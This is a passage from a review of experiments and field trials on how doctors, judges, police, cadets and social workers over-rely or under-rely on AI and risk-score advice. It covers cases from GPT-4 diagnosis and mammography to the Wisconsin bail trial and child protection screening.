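Experiments with planted errors are designed to detect overreliance, but underreliance can do just as much harm when the software is better than the doctor. People generally move only about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI moved about 54%.

*Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, a trial by Goh and colleagues, shows how much doctors can lose by making little use of good advice. In late 2023, physicians diagnosed written cases using either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that they scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians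 who submitted its answers unchanged would have scored 18 points higher than those without it, rather than 2.

Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine also reports that aversion to algorithmic advice is strongest among highly trained experts. The experience that helps radiologists recognize false alarms may therefore also lead them to reject correct ones.

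Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists in an experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, though much of it came from the same image.

These mistakes can cancel out when the radiologist and the AI agree. Suppose a disease has prior odds of 1 to 9, and the radiologist sees a sign that multiplies the odds by 4. The AI's reading of the whole image, which already includes this sign, multiplies them by 16. The correct odds are therefore 16 to 9, or a 64% risk. A radiologist who underweights the AI might multiply the odds by only 4 for its reading. She then multiplies by 4 again for the sign she saw, which counts it twice, and also arrives at 64%.

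When she and the AI disagree, the two mistakes reinforce each other. Suppose she sees a reassuring sign that divides the odds by 4, but the AI's reading already accounts for that sign and still multiplies the odds by 16. The right answer remains 64%. She again treats the AI's reading as multiplying the odds by only 4, then divides by 4 for her own sign and ends up back at 10%, in effect ignoring the AI when its reading is most informative.

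If radiologists combine the two sources this badly, a hospital may do better to divide the cases between them and the AI. Suppose the AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 scans and is wrong on 2% of those, while radiologists who see its advice are wrong on 5%. On the other 300, the AI is wrong on 25% and the radiologists on 15%. Across all 1,000 scans, the AI alone would make 89 errors and the radiologists would make 80. If the AI decided the first 700 and the radiologists decided the other 300, there would be 59 errors.

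The numbers are invented. The method has a serious weakness because it works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy among the hospital's own patients. Nobody would look at the 14 scans on which the AI was confident and wrong, so the hospital would also need to review a random sample of the AI's cases to learn whether such errors were increasing.

### Which remedies work

The most promising remedy with a measured effect on overreliance is a warning about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint by Qazi's team, reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an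 accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Three of the six recommendations were sound, so a warning that made physicians distrust every recommendation would probably have lowered their scores on those cases. The trial doesn't show whether the improvement came from the general accuracy figure or from the ratings for each case.

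The result may also depend on the kind of error. The researchers introduced the errors by altering the advice, and three other models had a fair chance of detecting them. But language models are trained on similar material, so they may share the same error about a rare disease. All three could then miss it, and the doctor would see a green light.

Explanations have done less well. Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians heatmaps showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the prediction. Some maps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The harm from biased predictions was lower with heatmaps, at 9.1 points instead of 11.3, but the confidence interval for this improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect. The break-even share of biased predictions rises from about 20% to 33% with heatmaps, but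 this increase is equally uncertain.

Explanations may also add little to sound advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the further gain wasn't statistically significant.

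Results vary with the form of explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy. In 22, including some of the same studies, some formats added mental effort or encouraged overreliance. For example, a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the software's conclusion, and a doctor may wrongly take that as evidence that the conclusion is sound.

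The effect of training is harder to assess. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did worse when the advice was wrong. But every participant had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 of its participants had been trained. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice.

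A hospital could also require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the software's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first. The article doesn't report how much accuracy improved when people decided first.

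Deciding before seeing the model's advice takes extra time and may make a doctor slower to accept a correct challenge to her diagnosis. It therefore makes most sense where overreliance is the main problem. It might have made matters worse in Goh and colleagues' trial, where physicians made little use of a model that performed much better than they did.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Researchers choose how often the advice is wrong, and this choice can determine whether AI appears to help. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the AI predictions came from a biased model, and AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 4.2 points on average. If only 5% had come from the biased model, with the same effect from each kind of prediction, average accuracy would have risen by 2.2 points. The average from an experiment with planted errors is therefore a poor estimate of a real system's effect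 unless the real error rate is similar.

The tool's error rate probably affects behaviour too. Clinicians who see the tool make mistakes in half of cases may become suspicious, in which case the experiments understate how readily they would follow a rare error on the ward. But many experiments give participants no feedback, so they never find out that the tool is unreliable.

The mix of patients in an experiment also affects how clinicians perform. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. Even without AI, the artificial setting led these radiologists to catch many more of the cancers, and raise many more false alarms, than the radiologists who had originally screened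 the same women.

A doctor in an experiment can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which would help her catch a wrong suggestion from the software. She also has no queue of patients waiting and no fear of a lawsuit. In real practice, these pressures could make her rely on the software more than in the experiment, or less if an error could seriously harm her patient.

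Most experiments last a single session, so they cannot show whether a hospital doctor who uses the same tool for years would learn where it fails or gradually stop checking it. A change in diagnostic accuracy also does not show how patients fare, since a doctor may correct a wrong first diagnosis before it does any harm. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only four measured patient outcomes.

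## Experiments on justice, policing and military decisions

While most of the medical experiments tested doctors, experiments on bail, face matching and military targets have mostly tested members of the public, who lack a judge's or an officer's training. These later experiments are useful for studying how a score changes judgement in general, but they are weaker evidence about what professionals do.

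### Predicting reoffending

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 American laypeople, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether each of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. Participants first made a prediction from a short description of the defendant. They then saw a computer program's prediction, learned that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer.

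Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. This figure understates the advice's influence, because they already agreed with the program 72% of the time. When they disagreed, they switched to its answer in 23% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, less than a fifth of the improvement they would have made by copying the program every time.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime. But participants had far more chances to switch to that prediction, since they initially disagreed with 1,149 predictions of no new crime and only 309 predictions of a new one. After subtracting people who moved away from the advice, the net shift toward it was 18% of disagreements when it predicted no new crime and 26% when it predicted one. By this measure, the program made people slightly more willing to accept a harsh prediction than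 a lenient one.

In follow-up experiments, participants were no more likely to take the program's advice when they learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, or when the researchers paid them for correct answers. They took it more often when they were paid to agree with the program. Each version had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The effect of paying for agreement still fits the idea that an institution can increase deference by rewarding it, whatever staff think of the software.

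Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found that laypeople gave a score much more weight. They recruited 554 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker estimated how likely 25 defendants were to miss a hearing or be arrested if released before trial. Some workers also saw a risk score, which was about as accurate as those that American courts use. They earned points for each estimate:

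Points = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% therefore earns 0.91 points if the defendant complies and 0.51 if not. For the false positive rate in the table, an estimate of at least 50% counts as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Algorithm alone |
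|---|---|---|---|
| Average points | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped, but people who saw it still did worse than the algorithm. They may even have done worse than someone who ignored the details of the cases and answered "30%" every time. In the full set of court records, 29.8% of released defendants broke the terms of their release. If the rate was the same in the experiment, answering "30%" every time would have earned an average of 0.791 points.

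On average, the score moved people's estimates 61% of the way from the unaided group's answer to the algorithm's. This is much more than in the Broward County experiment, possibly because participants there had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. They also answered yes or no, which can hide a small change of mind.

Green and Chen also found that participants were poor judges of when to rely on the score. The more confident people were in their own predictions, the worse they did, and their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had performed on the cases they saw.

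### Race and stereotypes

The score influenced estimates differently depending on the defendant's race. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than the unaided group's, people moved their estimates 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the algorithm's estimate was lower, its influence did not differ by race. The higher scores raised estimated risk by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This gap is small. It was statistically significant when the researchers analysed every estimate separately, but not when they averaged the estimates for each defendant.

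Participants also raised the algorithm's estimate more often for black defendants (30% of the time) than for white defendants (22%). Race did not explain these changes once the researchers accounted for other facts about the case. Participants added risk for earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings, which were more common among the black defendants. The algorithm had already included these factors, so participants in effect counted them twice, as doctors can with a sepsis alert. The score still improved predictions by a similar proportion for both groups, so removing it would not have made participants' predictions fairer overall.

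Public administration researchers use the term selective adherence for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Three Dutch experiments compared selective adherence with a general tendency to defer to algorithms. Participants received, from either an algorithm or a human expert, a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence.

In the first two experiments, members of the public deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source gave the advice. The third experiment tested civil servants and found neither greater deference to the algorithm nor a difference by ethnicity. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands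 of families of fraud, so the officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuitive judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. An officer who follows advice she already agrees with may not be relying on it, since she might have made the same decision without it.

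Trusting advice more when it matches your own view can also be reasonable. Suppose an officer is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question. She thinks a new system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time), and that its errors are independent of hers. If it agrees with her, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 60%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 34%. But an officer whose judgement is biased would make the same calculation, and would distrust the system when its advice could correct her bias. The experiment is therefore somewhat reassuring about faulty software, but it gives little reason to expect that fair software will correct unfair officers.

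### Matching faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested 376 paid volunteers in Maryland who were not recruited as trained examiners. The volunteers rated, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that each of 12 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from a human reviewer. For each pair, about half of the volunteers who saw labels were shown "same person" and the rest "different people", so the labels were right half the time.

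| | No label | "Same person" | "Different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs judged the same | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Different pairs judged the same | 19% | 25% | 17% |

Labels could have this effect by distracting people from the faces or by changing how much similarity they required before declaring a match. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two:

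Sensitivity = z(matching pairs judged the same) − z(different pairs judged the same)

Criterion = −½ × [z(matching pairs judged the same) + z(different pairs judged the same)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Distraction should lower sensitivity, because it would make people worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05, so people needed less similarity to call a pair the same when it was labeled "same".

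This is evidence that divided attention is not the only cause of deference. But the volunteers had no time limit and no other task, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a border officer with a queue would behave. The volunteers gave labels the same weight whether they came from a person or a computer, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than said they distrusted a computer's.

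Averaged over the matching and different pairs in the table, volunteers were right about 75.5% of the time without labels, 77.5% with correct labels and 70.5% with wrong ones. Wrong labels therefore lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, as in the medical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, though these small differences are imprecise.

When a face recognition system is nearly always right, people who move only slightly towards its answers lose most of its benefit. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people did better with a simulated system's help but never as well as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even when it erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people could judge correctly without help. A human check on such a system can therefore add errors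 without removing many.

Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could judge the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a third party could then combine the two judgments. This keeps the examiner's judgment independent, but it is hardly practical for an officer who has seconds to decide.

### Identifying military aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a survey experiment that Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz ran in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

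Overreliance was highest among people with a little knowledge of AI and lower among those with more, while people with the least tended slightly to reject its advice. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. Their measure of AI background combined knowledge with familiarity and experience. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so most high scorers had heard about AI or used it, but few had shown that they understood it.

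Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

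These rates include cases in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about one time in nine when the AI contradicted it, and the public about one time in three. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching was sensible even though it led to wrong answers. In the researchers' statistical model, practice scores did not explain the gap between the two groups, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

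The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to what they knew about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both conditions. Average trust in AI was nearly the same in both groups (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1), so similar attitudes again led to different reliance.

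Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets answered three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar. They all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets had also volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. The number of trials matches the total expected if the paper counted all AI advice in the easier rounds, including advice that agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were already right and kept their answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

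Cadets are not yet serving officers, and they made these decisions without a chain of command or any danger. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may respond differently.

### Comparison with medicine

Whether people seem to defer more in medicine depends on the measure.

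| Measure | Medicine | Justice, policing and the military |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved towards the advice | General practitioners: 54% | Public, pretrial risk: 61% |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones, as a share of cases | Pathology experts: about 7% | Public, aircraft: 9.0%; cadets: 3.9% |
| Fall in accuracy from right advice to wrong advice | Radiologists, mammograms: 37 to 60 points; clinicians, respiratory failure: about 14 points | Public, faces: about 7 points |

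The first two rows show no clear difference between the fields. The second row also depends on how often the advice was wrong, which was about half the time in the aircraft experiment. Only the third row shows a large gap, and most of it comes from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

That experiment gave radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. The face labels were no better than chance, and the Broward County participants knew that their program was wrong about a third of the time. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation errors when an aid had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Some of the difference between fields may therefore reflect how reliable researchers made the software seem.

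Ease of checking probably matters too. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect stated in its title, as one would expect if people rely more on software when they can see less for themselves. But Carragher and Hancock's participants missed errors even on easy pairs, so obvious mistakes can still get through. Nobody can check a prediction of reoffending when it is made, so a judge can at best ask whether the score omits something important.

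Professional identity is a weaker explanation. It could explain the Dutch officers' preference for their own judgement and perhaps the cadets' reluctance to switch, but radiologists have a strong professional identity and many still followed wrong suggestions.

Lay samples don't explain the gap either. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, and experienced radiologists resisted it better than inexperienced ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, experiments on laypeople should overestimate overreliance among professionals outside medicine.

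Experiments with laypeople also leave out much of the information a judge would use to disagree with a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants usually see a few relevant facts in the same format for every case, while judges also have police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's behaviour in court. Some of this material is useful evidence that the software lacks and some is a distraction, but either could lead judges to override a score more often than laypeople do.

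## Field trials in hospitals, courts and child protection

Researchers have to study real cases to find out how often judges override a score at work and whether those overrides matter. In a field trial, professionals receive a prediction in some of their cases but not in others. Researchers then compare the two sets of cases to see whether having the prediction changes decisions and outcomes, which they can't learn from a laboratory experiment.

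Field trials are worse than laboratory experiments at identifying overreliance, because nobody in a court knows at the time which defendants would reoffend. A field trial shows a benefit only if the professional looks at the prediction and changes a decision because of it, and the new decision improves someone's outcome. If a trial finds no benefit, any of these steps could have failed.

### A bail trial in Wisconsin

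From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between a signature bond, a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor checklist, which rates the risks of a missed hearing, a new crime and a new violent crime. A further formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

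*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county randomised the cases. A clerk numbered them in order of arrival. If a case's number ended in an even digit, the judge got a printout with the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family or record.

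The most detailed analyses cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. According to the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the judge made the recommended decision in 69.9% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, which overstates its influence because the judge usually made the recommended decision without seeing it.

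The same counts show how often the judge set cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge had the score, they were stricter in cases where it recommended bail and more lenient in cases where it didn't. These changes almost cancelled out, so the judge would seem to have ignored the score if we looked only at the overall bail rate.

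Showing the judge the score reduced disagreements with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, or by about a fifth. This is similar to the Broward County experiment, in which laypeople switched to the program's answer in 23% of disagreements. But Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that a single judge held the hearings, so another judge might have responded very differently.

### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

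The selective labels problem makes it hard to tell whether the decisions improved. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. Court records show when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends or misses a hearing, but not when a judge sets cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

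Randomisation still lets the researchers calculate the change in needless bail. The groups with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or needless bail, so:

Change in needless bail = −(change in the share who get a signature bond and behave well)

In the early counts from Imai and colleagues, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and committed no new crime when judges did not have the score, compared with 53.1% when they did. Needless bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so the two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points.

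That difference could easily be due to chance. The raw counts are consistent with anything from a 9-point fall in errors to a rise of about 5.5 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between defendants and also found no significant change in errors about new crimes, violent crimes or missed hearings.

The score never decided a case by itself, so the researchers had to estimate how well it would have done alone. When the judge and the score agree, they make the same errors, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. In the group without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the records show what those people did next. The judge also set bail for 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done if released on one.

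Suppose 60 of the 195 committed a new crime. Following the score would have avoided those 60 errors but led to needless bail for the other 135, a net increase of 75 errors. For the 89 people with unknown outcomes, following it could have led to anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the judge made to 89 more. Across both groups, the result could have ranged from 14 fewer errors to 164 more.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by using data from both groups. They found that following the score alone would have led to more needless bail, especially for non-white defendants, without clearly reducing the number of offenders missed. They also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

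Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each error is. For missed hearings, the judge clearly did better if a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. The threshold for violent crime is 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. Many people would consider a violent offence more than three times as bad as a needless bail, and for them the data don't show whether the judge did better.

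### Why crime did not change

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show larger changes among high-risk defendants. For people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, signature bonds fell from 58% of decisions to 45% when the score was available, while bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

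Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have ranked risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high ratings for missing court missed hearings only modestly more often than those with low ratings. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

If that estimate is right, even a large improvement in the judge's decisions would barely have affected crime. Suppose the score had changed 56 decisions in every 1,000, all of them from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail deterred 5% of those defendants, these changes would have prevented about three offences per 1,000 cases. A trial with fewer than 5,000 cases could not reliably detect such a small effect.

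The county ended randomization before these results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### Overrides in Virginia and elsewhere

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence fell over time. If judges had grown complacent, its influence should have risen. They may have learned when the tool was wrong, or they may have lost interest in it.

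Judges' departures from the advice are less reassuring. Age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool's advice implied, while black defendants tended to get longer ones. Discretion may therefore have let judges use relevant facts that the tool lacked, but it may also have let bias in. In a simulation, always following the tool led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. However, the simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it doesn't solve the selective labels problem.

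Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. To learn why, the researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct.

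Both groups used information the algorithm lacked, but the better judges used information more relevant to the risk. The sample is small, so this evidence is tentative, but it suggests that courts should track the outcomes of each judge's overrides, since limiting overrides for everyone would also restrict the judges who improve on the algorithm.

### Do judges rely too much on scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest that judges rely too heavily on software or use it as a mental shortcut. They point to frequent overrides, the lack of measurable benefit or harm in Wisconsin, and the tool's declining influence in Virginia. These findings are good evidence against the fear that judges simply follow the score.

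Overrides are weaker evidence against overreliance, because a judge may reject correct recommendations and follow wrong ones. Suppose a judge receives 100 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and overrides 30. If ten of those overrides are correct, the judge has followed 30 wrong recommendations and rejected 20 right ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Wisconsin judge did not necessarily override the recommendations that were wrong. The judge also set bail about 8 percentage points more often after seeing a recommendation for bail, and some of those extra decisions may have been overreliance on an unnecessarily harsh score.

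The reviewers also describe the effect of risk tools as very modest at most, but one analysis they cite shows a larger effect. Across 22 observational studies, risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. With that reduction, a court that used to jail 40% of defendants would jail about 30%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their evidence is overwhelmingly American and that they did not search exhaustively. Most of the studies they covered were published in English. The American tools are usually simple checklists that judges are free to ignore, and in Wisconsin lawyers could give the judge information that the score left out. Judges could defer more in a country where they see only the file, or where a recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects. They might also defer more to a more accurate tool,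 because they would see it fail less often.

### Child protection

Child protection provides the clearest evidence that a score can help people even when they don't follow it mechanically. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in an American county. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers has minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. The teams investigate about 30% of reports and don't have the capacity to visit every family.

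For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could consult software that gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. The score used past child welfare records that workers could already look up. The teams did not have to consult the software, but they did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the software, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. If the software helped only when a team opened it, and those cases were otherwise typical, admissions in those cases would have fallen by up to about 29% (21/0.73). An index of harm that the researchers built from hospital records also improved by 0.05 standard deviations. The software helped workers protect children from the most severe 1% of harm, a range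 that includes more than half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment.

Teams with the software investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, although they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. A measure of how often workers followed the score would not have shown this improvement. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judge agreed with the score more often, but outcomes did not improve.

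Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help a child, which is different from how much danger the child is in. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of harm, and a visit would lower it to 38% because social workers are already involved. Another has a 15% risk, and a visit would lower it to 5%. Visiting the second child would prevent five times as much harm on average, though the first has the higher risk score.

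The teams' notes support this explanation. With the software, teams paid more attention to family structure and to what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers said they were unsure. Having the score may have let teams spend less time searching old records and more discussing the new allegation.

The software also appears to have reduced unnecessary scrutiny of Black families. Without it, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after adjusting for differences in risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no resulting increase in harm. But only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest increase.

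Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the software did better than the software would have done alone, and that forcing teams to investigate every high-scoring child would not have helped. These estimates depend on assumptions because the software did not make decisions alone for any group of families. Hospital records also omit untreated injuries and most emotional harm. The trial belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team developed the software, though the researchers registered the experiment in advance.

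Independent trials elsewhere would show whether the benefit depends on these teams. Grimon and Mills cite a trial of similar software at another agency, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted that trial, and it was too small to show whether children were safer.

### Hospitals

Field studies in hospitals can also show a large apparent benefit without showing that the software caused it. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, summarise a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This implies death rates of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. If the prompt response caused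 the difference, it saved about one life for every 30 patients.

The researchers did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded. Suppose half of patients have obvious symptoms and a 12% risk of death, while the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Suppose also that clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts for the first group and 40% for the second. Even if prompt confirmation had no effect on mortality, 14.7% of patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed would die, compared with 18.0% of the rest, a difference of 3.3 points.

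The study adjusted for differences between patients, so this explanation holds only if the adjustment missed some. A real benefit is plausible, since Azamfirei and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in antibiotics to a 4% to 7% increase in the risk of death. But the study compared fast and slow responses to alerts, so it can't show how many patients would have died in a hospital without TREWS, where doctors might have recognised many of the same cases themselves.

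Sweden's MASAI trial avoids this weakness because it randomly assigned women attending breast screening to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found more cancers and had far fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and may have been missed at screening. These were no more common with AI support, which suggests the reduced reading didn't cause radiologists to miss dangerous cancers more often.

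### Repeated use and loss of skill

A short trial can miss gradual changes in how professionals use software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects, which an invented example can illustrate:

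| Doctor's experience with the software | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 80% |
| Has it for the first time | 86% |
| Has had it for every case so far and still has it | 82% |
| Had it for every earlier case but has just lost it | 76% |

The immediate effect of getting the software is a gain of 6 points (86 − 80). The habituation effect is a loss of 4 points (82 − 86), perhaps because the doctor has stopped checking its output. Adding the two gives the global effect, a gain of 2 points over never having had the software. The fourth effect, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, is the change in how well the doctor works without the software, here a loss of 4 points (76 − 80).

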